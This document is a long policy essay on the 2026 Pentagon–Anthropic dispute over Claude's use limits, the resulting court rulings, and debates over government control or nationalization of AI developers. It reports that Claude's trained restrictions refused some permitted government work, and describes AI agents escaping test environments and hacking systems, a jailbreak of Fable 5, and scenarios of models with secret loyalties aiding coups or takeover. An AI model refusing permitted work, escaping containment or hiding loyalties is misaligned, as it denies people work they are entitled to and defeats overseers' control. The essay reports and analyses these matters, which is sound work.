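The fullest record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the two lawsuits that followed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 it also made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

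That autumn the department discussed putting Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to obey existing law would not protect people enough. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

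On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

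Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. On its face, this barred a company that catered for an army base from paying for Claude to do its accounts.

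### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws that let the department exclude risky suppliers of information technology.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passed it in | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
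| What the supplier loses | Work on national security systems | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts under them |
| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

Both laws require the department to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither gives it any right to the supplier's product.

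Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the department's reasons for the designation under section 3252 in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He wrote that this risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an "approval role" in operations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It had grown again, he wrote, when someone at the company questioned how the military was using Claude in a current operation.

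### The government's case

An army cannot plan to use a tool if it does not know when the tool will refuse. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that Anthropic writes, and no customer can inspect a model and list everything it will refuse to do. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing government work. The majority added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

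Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but an officer in the middle of an attack might not have time to call.

The other half of the argument is about who should decide. AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. AFPI argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should set the terms of war, and that a supplier that can withhold or change critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage for the attack at Sevastopol is the kind of decision AFPI has in mind.

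The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* makes a similar point without taking the administration's side, arguing that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and has a legitimacy that a company lacks. It finds the Pentagon's position defensible for now, provided that civilians oversee how the AI is used. It also quotes Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, who wrote that "it might be better" if building AI with general human-level ability were a government project.

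### Anthropic's case

Anthropic could not have done what Michael feared in his memo. Once it hands a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see what users type, change the model or switch it off. To provide an update, it has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they use it. SpaceX has far more power over a Starshield terminal than Anthropic had over a copy of Claude on a military network. The two limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

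The department changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and the department's lawyers later warned that a future version might be "poisoned". They also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other companies' models.

The government's best-documented examples of refusals come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This is a good answer to the charge of sabotage but a weaker one to the worry about reliability, because a refusal that Anthropic trains into a model remains after delivery, whether or not the company can access the model.

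Anthropic's simplest argument was that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it without making a damaging declaration. Its lawyer told the appeals court this in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department's own conduct supports this argument. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Weeks later, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports cited in the California order said the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

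### Why the courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the department had not explained why milder measures would fail. She ruled that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company, and that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they dropped Claude on Trump's instructions.

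Anthropic lost one argument, based on the steel seizure case. Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the constitutional power to give his order. She also accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In the California case, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that restoring all the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

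On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the ruling depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read it as skilful control, with no need for a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for acting did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been aiming at "nefarious actors" who work by deceit. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, shares her concern.

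The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two laws, because an American company fits much more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government told the appeals court in September that the designations were separate actions under different laws.

On free speech, however, the courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Katsas relied on the sequence of events, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The department acted only after Amodei rejected the contract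 term. Lin relied on the department's stated reasons, including the passage about the press in Michael's memo.

Katsas is probably right that the refusal to sign started the dispute. But a disagreement over contract terms does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the memo plainly counts the company's public criticism against it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects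 the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision too.

Until a court changes one of the rulings, contractors can use Claude for everything except their work for the Pentagon.

### Early access to new models

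In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave the model to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software, and briefed several government agencies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too dangerous for their makers to release like any other product.

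The White House withdrew a draft executive order on the subject in late May and issued a slightly different version in June. The order sets up a 30-day period in which a developer can give the government access to a new model before release. Officials then test the model using classified benchmarks and must keep the company's information confidential. Participation is voluntary, and the order rejects any system of licences or advance approval.

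"Voluntary" may overstate the developers' freedom. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation before a major launch. They had just watched Anthropic lose its defence work over a contract term. But a company that ignores this expectation breaks no law, so it is a weaker form of control than a licence.

### The restriction on Fable 5

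A disagreement arose almost immediately that the new arrangement failed to settle. That June, the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for the general public. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to make the model ignore its safeguards, but had not given evidence or details. The company maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

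Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, reportedly warned US officials. The Cairo Review infers that several agencies took part, probably including the Commerce Department and the NSA, but much of the story is classified or disputed. According to the Cairo Review, officials, AI developers and cloud providers improvised a decision, and it is unclear who had the authority to make it.

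None of the powers described in the previous section clearly fits this restriction. Export controls would normally reach only foreign users, and the June order doesn't let the government veto a release. If the restriction also reached Americans, it probably worked because Anthropic cooperated.

The restriction did not keep this line of models off the market for long. Anthropic announced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. The episode may still have hurt American developers abroad. The Cairo Review predicts that foreign governments and businesses will find Chinese models more attractive if Washington can interrupt access to American ones without explanation. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so customers can keep copies that nobody else can switch off.

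### Proposals for public stakes

President Trump began talking about public stakes in AI companies in early June. He said the shares "could be given to the American public", and on 10 June he promised to invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss the idea. A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. This account comes from Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), a hostile article that describes the plan as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

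The 50 per cent stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would have been worth ten times as much, $426 billion. His proposal is not law, and OpenAI's proposal was only an offer when the press reported it.

Owning half the ordinary shares could give the government a decisive vote, unless the founders held shares with extra votes. A 5 per cent holding would give it almost no control, and might suit OpenAI. The company was trying to reduce political pressure, and a government that owns shares in a developer has a financial reason to treat it leniently.

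### Bills that would let the government block a model

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each proposal would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

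Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the licensing system that the June order rejected. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Most of its provisions would not take effect for eighteen months.

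Another draft, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far more capable than humans. The Cairo Review describes this wording as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy.

All three December proposals would give the government a way to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hegseth complained about a different problem, that he could not use a model as he liked.

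### China steers its developers

The Cairo Review argues that China's government has less reason to seize a private company because it has more ways to pressure one. Developers must file and register their models. They also face data rules, cybersecurity reviews and informal instructions from officials. The state can direct computing power to favoured projects, buy from companies that cooperate and pair them with state-owned enterprises. The Communist Party has its own channels into private firms. The essay calls this "state steering".

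Beijing could also lose from a takeover, because its best AI developers depend on young engineers who could leave, on open research and on competition between firms in several cities. Official plans promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and more access to computing power. The Cairo Review takes these promises as evidence that Beijing knows it cannot get leading models by command alone. This is the governor's dilemma again, as officials worry that a developer under tight control would lose the abilities that made it worth controlling.

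The essay relies largely on policy documents, which are better evidence of Beijing's aims than of its results. It also finds no sign that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work. If they aren't, Beijing has had less occasion for a dispute like the Pentagon's. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused a military use, so outsiders mostly have to assume how strong the state's control is.

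### Europe can keep a model out

The European Union has the clearest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

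The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research means the law does not cover such tests.

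These powers let the European Commission stop an American company from selling a model in Europe, but not force the company to supply one. A European army that came to rely on Claude or ChatGPT would depend on an American company's willingness to keep supplying it, much as Ukraine depends on SpaceX for Starlink.

### How far control has moved

The table matches each measure to the nearest of the means from the first section, which ran from contract terms to abolition.

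| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Nearest means | Control the government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clauses | Pentagon policy | Contract terms | Suppliers that sign cannot forbid a lawful use |
| Exclusion of Claude, section 4713 | In force, rehearing requested | Refusal to buy | None over Claude |
| Section 3252 designation and wider bans | Ruled unlawful | Refusal to buy, plus a boycott | None |
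| June executive order | In force, voluntary for developers | Lighter than licensing | Early information |
| Fable 5 restriction | Temporary | Licensing, without a clear law | A say over one release |
| Public stakes | Proposals | Minority stake, or half the shares | Depends on the size and the rights attached |
| Three bills in Congress | Not law | Licensing | Power to block a model |
| EU powers | Law since August | Licensing and supervision | Power to keep a model off the EU market |
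| Chinese filings, data rules and guidance | In force | Licensing and supervision | Influence over release, data and computing power |

The Cairo Review says that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. Policy is moving in that direction, since officials now see more of what developers are doing and see it earlier. But the term overstates how much control the government has taken, because the June order depends on developers' consent, and the Fable 5 restriction probably did too.

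The exclusion of Claude is the harshest measure the US government has taken against an AI developer, but it gave the Pentagon no control over Claude. It made the Pentagon less dependent on Anthropic and showed other suppliers that they could be punished for refusing its terms. The effect of that warning is uncertain, because OpenAI signed a defence contract within hours of the break with Anthropic and said it had secured the same safeguards that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". If OpenAI described its contract accurately, the Pentagon had agreed to much of what it punished Anthropic for requesting.

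## How far do the historical cases apply to AI developers?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic revived a debate over whether governments should take over AI developers. Both sides of that debate cite earlier companies that held strategic capabilities but draw very different lessons from them.

### Can governments still master companies?

William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, thinks states can control AI developers. In August 2026 he argued in The New York Times that the Company's fate shows "states can master corporations", even one with an army twice the size of Britain's. According to Common Dreams, he believes governments still have the tools but lack "the political nerve to use them".

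Dalrymple argues that Britain was slow to rein in the East India Company partly because politicians had a stake in it. About 40 per cent of MPs held Company stock, and one in 20 sat on its board. He thinks American technology companies are gaining similar influence through campaign spending and closer ties to the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. In the Italian translation of his essay, *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo* (2026), Dalrymple concedes that these companies have no standing armies or territory, but says they influence battlefields, especially in Ukraine.

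The East India Company's history supports Dalrymple's view that a state can win, but the time it took is discouraging. Parliament gained much of its control when the Company needed something, such as a loan in 1773 or a new charter every twenty years, and AI developers have no charter to renew. The final takeover in 1858 also required little political courage, because ministers had been able to overrule the Company on policy for more than seventy years.

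### The case for public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the US government to take AI developers from their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) points out that some of the developers' researchers think AI could kill everyone. He also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, which by his account would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. Some readers thought he was calling for a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and named the Defense Production Act as the means of taking the companies.

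That Act has not authorized requisition since 1953, and the Constitution requires just compensation, so Ackerman's plan would probably fail in court. The plan also has few precedents in Britain or the United States, where governments usually paid even when they had a legal right to cancel a company's powers. Russia's absorption of Wagner is closer to what he proposes.

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion about control, though not necessarily ownership. In Asia Times he argues that a state must have a monopoly on force, so it cannot let a private company hold something as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Many people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, expect AI to become that powerful. Smith thinks that if they are right, every government will try to seize control of it in some way. But European rulers let trading companies keep armies for more than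 two centuries and their states survived, although those armies, unlike an AI model, were mostly far from home.

Other supporters care more about who benefits. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders asks who will "own and control that future". *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalizing the companies only after they fail financially. The government would then run their research and product development like a national laboratory, with closer oversight from Congress, and their computing centres like local water or electricity utilities.

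Waiting for a company to fail before taking control of it has good precedents. Parliament first gained real control over the East India Company when the Company ran out of money, and the Dutch state took over a company that was nearly bankrupt. But a bankrupt railway still has its track, and Schneier and Sanders say that AI models lose their value within months. They also want to cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. A government that followed this plan could end up with old models and few of the people who know how to build new ones.

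Some on the left also have doubts about nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that public ownership does not guarantee democratic control. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a tool for cheapening labour, whoever owns it.

### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning government ownership, and "soft" versions such as minority stakes. He argues that officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and that companies would compete to please officials instead of customers.

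Thierer's best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn had written in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to protect the companies they rely on. President Jimmy Carter put him in charge of the board a few years later, and Kahn decided that the only solution was to abolish it. Thierer says communications regulators also protected regional and national monopolies, and that those markets stagnated.

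Both examples involve regulation of private companies, so they are better evidence against licensing than against state ownership. RCA's early years support Thierer's claim about capture, since the Navy helped to create a private company that then refused to sell radio tubes to its competitors. Stagnation is harder to establish, because naval money and protection from patent suits sped up the development of radio, and the state had a large part in creating the internet, which he presents as a triumph of private experiment. Studies of nationalized industries also disagree, finding productivity losses in oil but none in India's railways.

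He also argues that officials with a stake in an AI developer could press it to change what its model tells people. Michael Bloomberg, founder of the media company Bloomberg, worries about propaganda as well. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks public stakes would turn the federal government from a regulator into an investor and lead to "cronyism".

### Has control grown by stages?

In 2024 some AI safety researchers predicted that the US government would neither seize AI developers nor leave them alone. It would add one form of control after another as its security worries grew, and nationalize a company outright only as a last resort. They called this soft nationalization. The Cairo Review expects something similar and describes three stages before any takeover:

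- visibility, through reporting rules and tests of models
- conditional permission, with a government say over who can use risky models
- operational integration, including secret projects and priority access for the state

It lists four events that could speed this up: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Even then, it argues that developers are more likely to become like defence contractors, privately owned but closely supervised, than to become government agencies.

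The 2024 forecast has so far been right on its main point, since the government has seized no developer, and right that officials would use many different methods. But control has not grown steadily. The government rescinded its 2023 order that made developers report their safety tests, and the early access it set up in June 2026 is voluntary. The Cairo Review's stages have also not come in order. Defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude from 2024, and Anthropic later placed engineers inside the NSA, but Congress has still not passed a law letting officials block a model.

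The forecasters also expected Washington to avoid measures that might hold back American AI, but the government's treatment of Anthropic seems inconsistent with that. They thought nationalization would require a huge ideological change, yet the Trump administration has readily bought stakes in private companies. The Cato Institute counts stakes of various kinds in 20 companies, though Fortune (2026) notes that the figure is contested.

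A prediction that government control will gradually increase is hard to disprove, because almost any new rule seems to confirm it. It would be easier to test if the forecasters had said which powers the government would have by a certain date. Among the earlier cases, the East India Company lost its powers gradually, but the American railways went from ordinary price regulation to full government control within days.

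### How AI differs from earlier capabilities

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says the state plays a smaller role in AI than it did in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. This is right about nuclear weapons, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) traces to a wartime government programme, but less convincing about telecommunications, where Marconi and AT&T were private companies.

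| Feature of AI | Effect on government control | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Models can be copied | Easier to obtain, harder to contain | Radio patents in 1918 |
| Skilled staff can leave | Harder | Executive Outcomes |
| Large computing sites are fixed and visible | Easier | Railways |
| More than a billion people use AI | Harder to take over, easier to regulate | Railways |
| Several companies compete | Easier to replace one, harder to control all | Security contractors in Iraq |
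| Capability changes within months | Harder | Wireless from 1914 to 1918 |

In 1918 the US Navy could override a patent, but it still needed a factory to make the tubes. A government that obtains a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. A copy on a military network also avoids Ukraine's problem with Starlink, because the developer cannot slow it down remotely. But *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that weights can spread around the world within hours. Easy copying therefore helps a government use a model but makes it harder to keep the model from everyone else, since seizing the developer would not retrieve a stolen copy.

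A government that takes over an AI developer could lose the staff it needs. South Africa got rid of Executive Outcomes, but the company's soldiers could sell their skills abroad. AI researchers can move even more easily, and jhallard emphasises how much of a developer's ability is tacit knowledge, which people have learned by practice and may never have written down. Most British railway workers stayed when the railways were nationalised in 1948, but they had few other railways to work for. The problem could shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, because a government would then need fewer of the people who might refuse to work for it.

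**Computing sites.** Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. This makes a training site about as easy to find as a railway junction, though they warn that this could change. Officials can also work through the companies that own the computers. After Amazon reportedly alerted officials to a problem with Anthropic's Fable 5, the Cairo Review suggested that cloud providers might become regulators of a kind. But developers can rent computers in other countries, and some free models run on a laptop. Controlling large sites is therefore more useful for preventing the training of new models than for stopping people from using existing ones.

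**Civilian users.** When the US government ran the railways, it became responsible for late trains and price rises. A government that took over a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people would likewise be responsible for its failures and price rises. It would also be responsible for what the chatbot writes, a problem the railways did not raise because they only delivered newspapers. Civilian income makes a developer less dependent on military contracts, but a large civilian market also gives leverage to regulators who can restrict access to it, as the European Union can.

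Competition among companies helps a government that wants a reliable supplier. The State Department could give Blackwater's work to Triple Canopy, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. But competition is little help to a government that wants to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, because it would have to control every company close to having that ability, including foreign ones.

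Vacuum tubes went from rare to standard naval equipment in about four years, which was fast for the time, but the main AI developers release better models every few months. Japan passed a railway purchase law fifteen years after its first attempt, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take eighteen months to start. A government that moved at either speed would be making rules for models no longer in use.

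*The Invisible Charter* compares countries without their own AI developers to the parts of Asia where the East India Company arrived as a trader and ended up governing. It argues that these countries cannot inspect, reproduce or refuse the AI systems they depend on. The comparison is reasonable as far as trade goes, but the Company won Bengal with soldiers. Countries without developers can also use free models that nobody can switch off, if those models are good enough for the job.

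### Too much power for a company, or for a government

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, describes in Planned Obsolescence how a company could become too powerful for its state to control. The leading developers have been within a few months of each other for some time. If AI begins to greatly speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability. The police and the army might then need the leading company's models to defend themselves against those same models. If the models followed the chief executive's instructions instead of the law, the government could no longer trust its own systems. The company might also keep its best models to itself and use them to design weapons.

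Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group inside a government or company seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. They could build systems with secret loyalties, which would pass every test and later act for one person. Or they could keep the best models for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI. The group might not need to control a whole army, since a few battalions were sometimes enough in past coups if they could stop other forces from intervening.

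The historical cases are somewhat reassuring about whether companies will use force against their own governments. The East India Company had more soldiers than Britain but did not use them against the government in London, where it relied on loans and friendly MPs. Wagner marched on Moscow but gave up the same day. Both depended on their state, the Company for its privileges and Wagner for money and artillery shells. A company that could design and build its own weapons might not depend on its government in these ways, and none of the earlier cases shows what would happen then.

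The record on governments has a similar gap, because past coups and takeovers all depended on human soldiers and clerks. Rulers have often needed the cooperation of people who could refuse it. The East India Company's European troops protested when Britain transferred them to the Crown, and some of Wagner's men in Mali would not serve under the defence ministry. Past cases can show how much such refusals mattered, but Forethought's main worry is that AI could make the people who might refuse unnecessary.

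A measure that reduces one of these dangers can increase the other. Barnett and Scher expect a single American government project to make safeguards easier to apply and limit the spread of dangerous models. But they rate the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as high, and would rather build the means for an international halt to AI development. Keeping several companies evenly matched would stop any one from dominating, but Cotra points out that a close race leaves less time for safety work.

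Some measures would help with both dangers. Cotra and Forethought both want developers to train models to obey the law rather than a particular leader, and to let outsiders verify this. Both also want more people to have access to the most capable models. Cotra would require a company to sell any model it uses internally, which would have complicated Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public.

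Obeying the law is not a complete answer either. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

### Lessons for governments

Governments should settle who may restrict or switch off a service before they need to use that power. An agreement could name the officials who can order a restriction, require a record of each order, and specify whether the service continues during a dispute. Britain prepared its railway powers in 1871 and used them smoothly in 1914. In 2026, by contrast, nobody would admit to ordering the Starshield limits, and officials had to improvise over Fable 5. The best counterexample is the steel seizure of 1952, when President Truman ignored the procedures Congress had laid down. Even then, those procedures gave the Supreme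 Court a reason to stop him.

A second supplier is valuable, as the replacement of Blackwater showed. Forethought recommends several independent suppliers for military AI, partly to make a coup harder. But when the US Navy tried to support a competitor to RCA, the competitor ended up in a joint venture that RCA controlled. A second AI supplier may also have the same weaknesses as the first, because companies train their models in broadly similar ways.

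Public money should come with conditions, which are easiest to obtain while a company still needs the money. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) argues that the US government took on the risks of building railways in the nineteenth century while the companies kept the rewards, because it had not set clear expectations first. Britain did attach conditions to its loan to the East India Company in 1773, but a government that rescues a company can easily start making policy for it. Parliament passed the Tea Act that year to help the Company sell its surplus tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party. Dalrymple says that this law "cost Britain 13 colonies" (quoted by the blogger Joe is Wypoxic in *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus*, 2026), though the American Revolution had other causes.

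A government that takes over a developer will need to keep its staff. Britain kept the railway managers in 1948 and the East India Company's London office in 1858, and both services continued. But keeping people together is not always enough. Russia moved whole Wagner units into Africa Corps, and they became more cautious and less willing to fight.

No single official should control a government's most capable AI. Forethought wants rules that stop any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The best historical support is indirect. Congress refused to let the Navy keep its wartime monopoly of radio, and the courts stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills, so other institutions could still overrule a president or a department. But divided control can cause conflict. Three of the four councillors whom Parliament appointed alongside Warren Hastings in 1773 regularly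 outvoted him, and the council quarrelled with the new court.

### Lessons for developers

A developer should say early which uses it will refuse and what it can do to stop them. Clearer technical terms might have removed the basis for the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. But Anthropic is also the best counterexample to this advice, because the government knew about its two limits, had accepted them in an earlier contract, and still punished the company for keeping them.

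A developer also takes a risk when it uses its control of a service against competitors. Marconi refused to exchange messages with competitors' equipment, which led governments to ban such refusals by treaty. But RCA behaved in much the same way after 1920 and kept its restrictions for years.

Outside checks can protect a developer as well as the public. When the East India Company tried to keep its Indian trade monopoly in 1813, its accounts were too muddled to support its case. An AI developer that claims to have a safe model, or to be unable to interfere with a customer's copy, will similarly need evidence that outsiders can check. Inspection does not guarantee obedience, though. The Company refused to recall Hastings in 1782, even though it had been sending ministers copies of its Indian correspondence for nine years.
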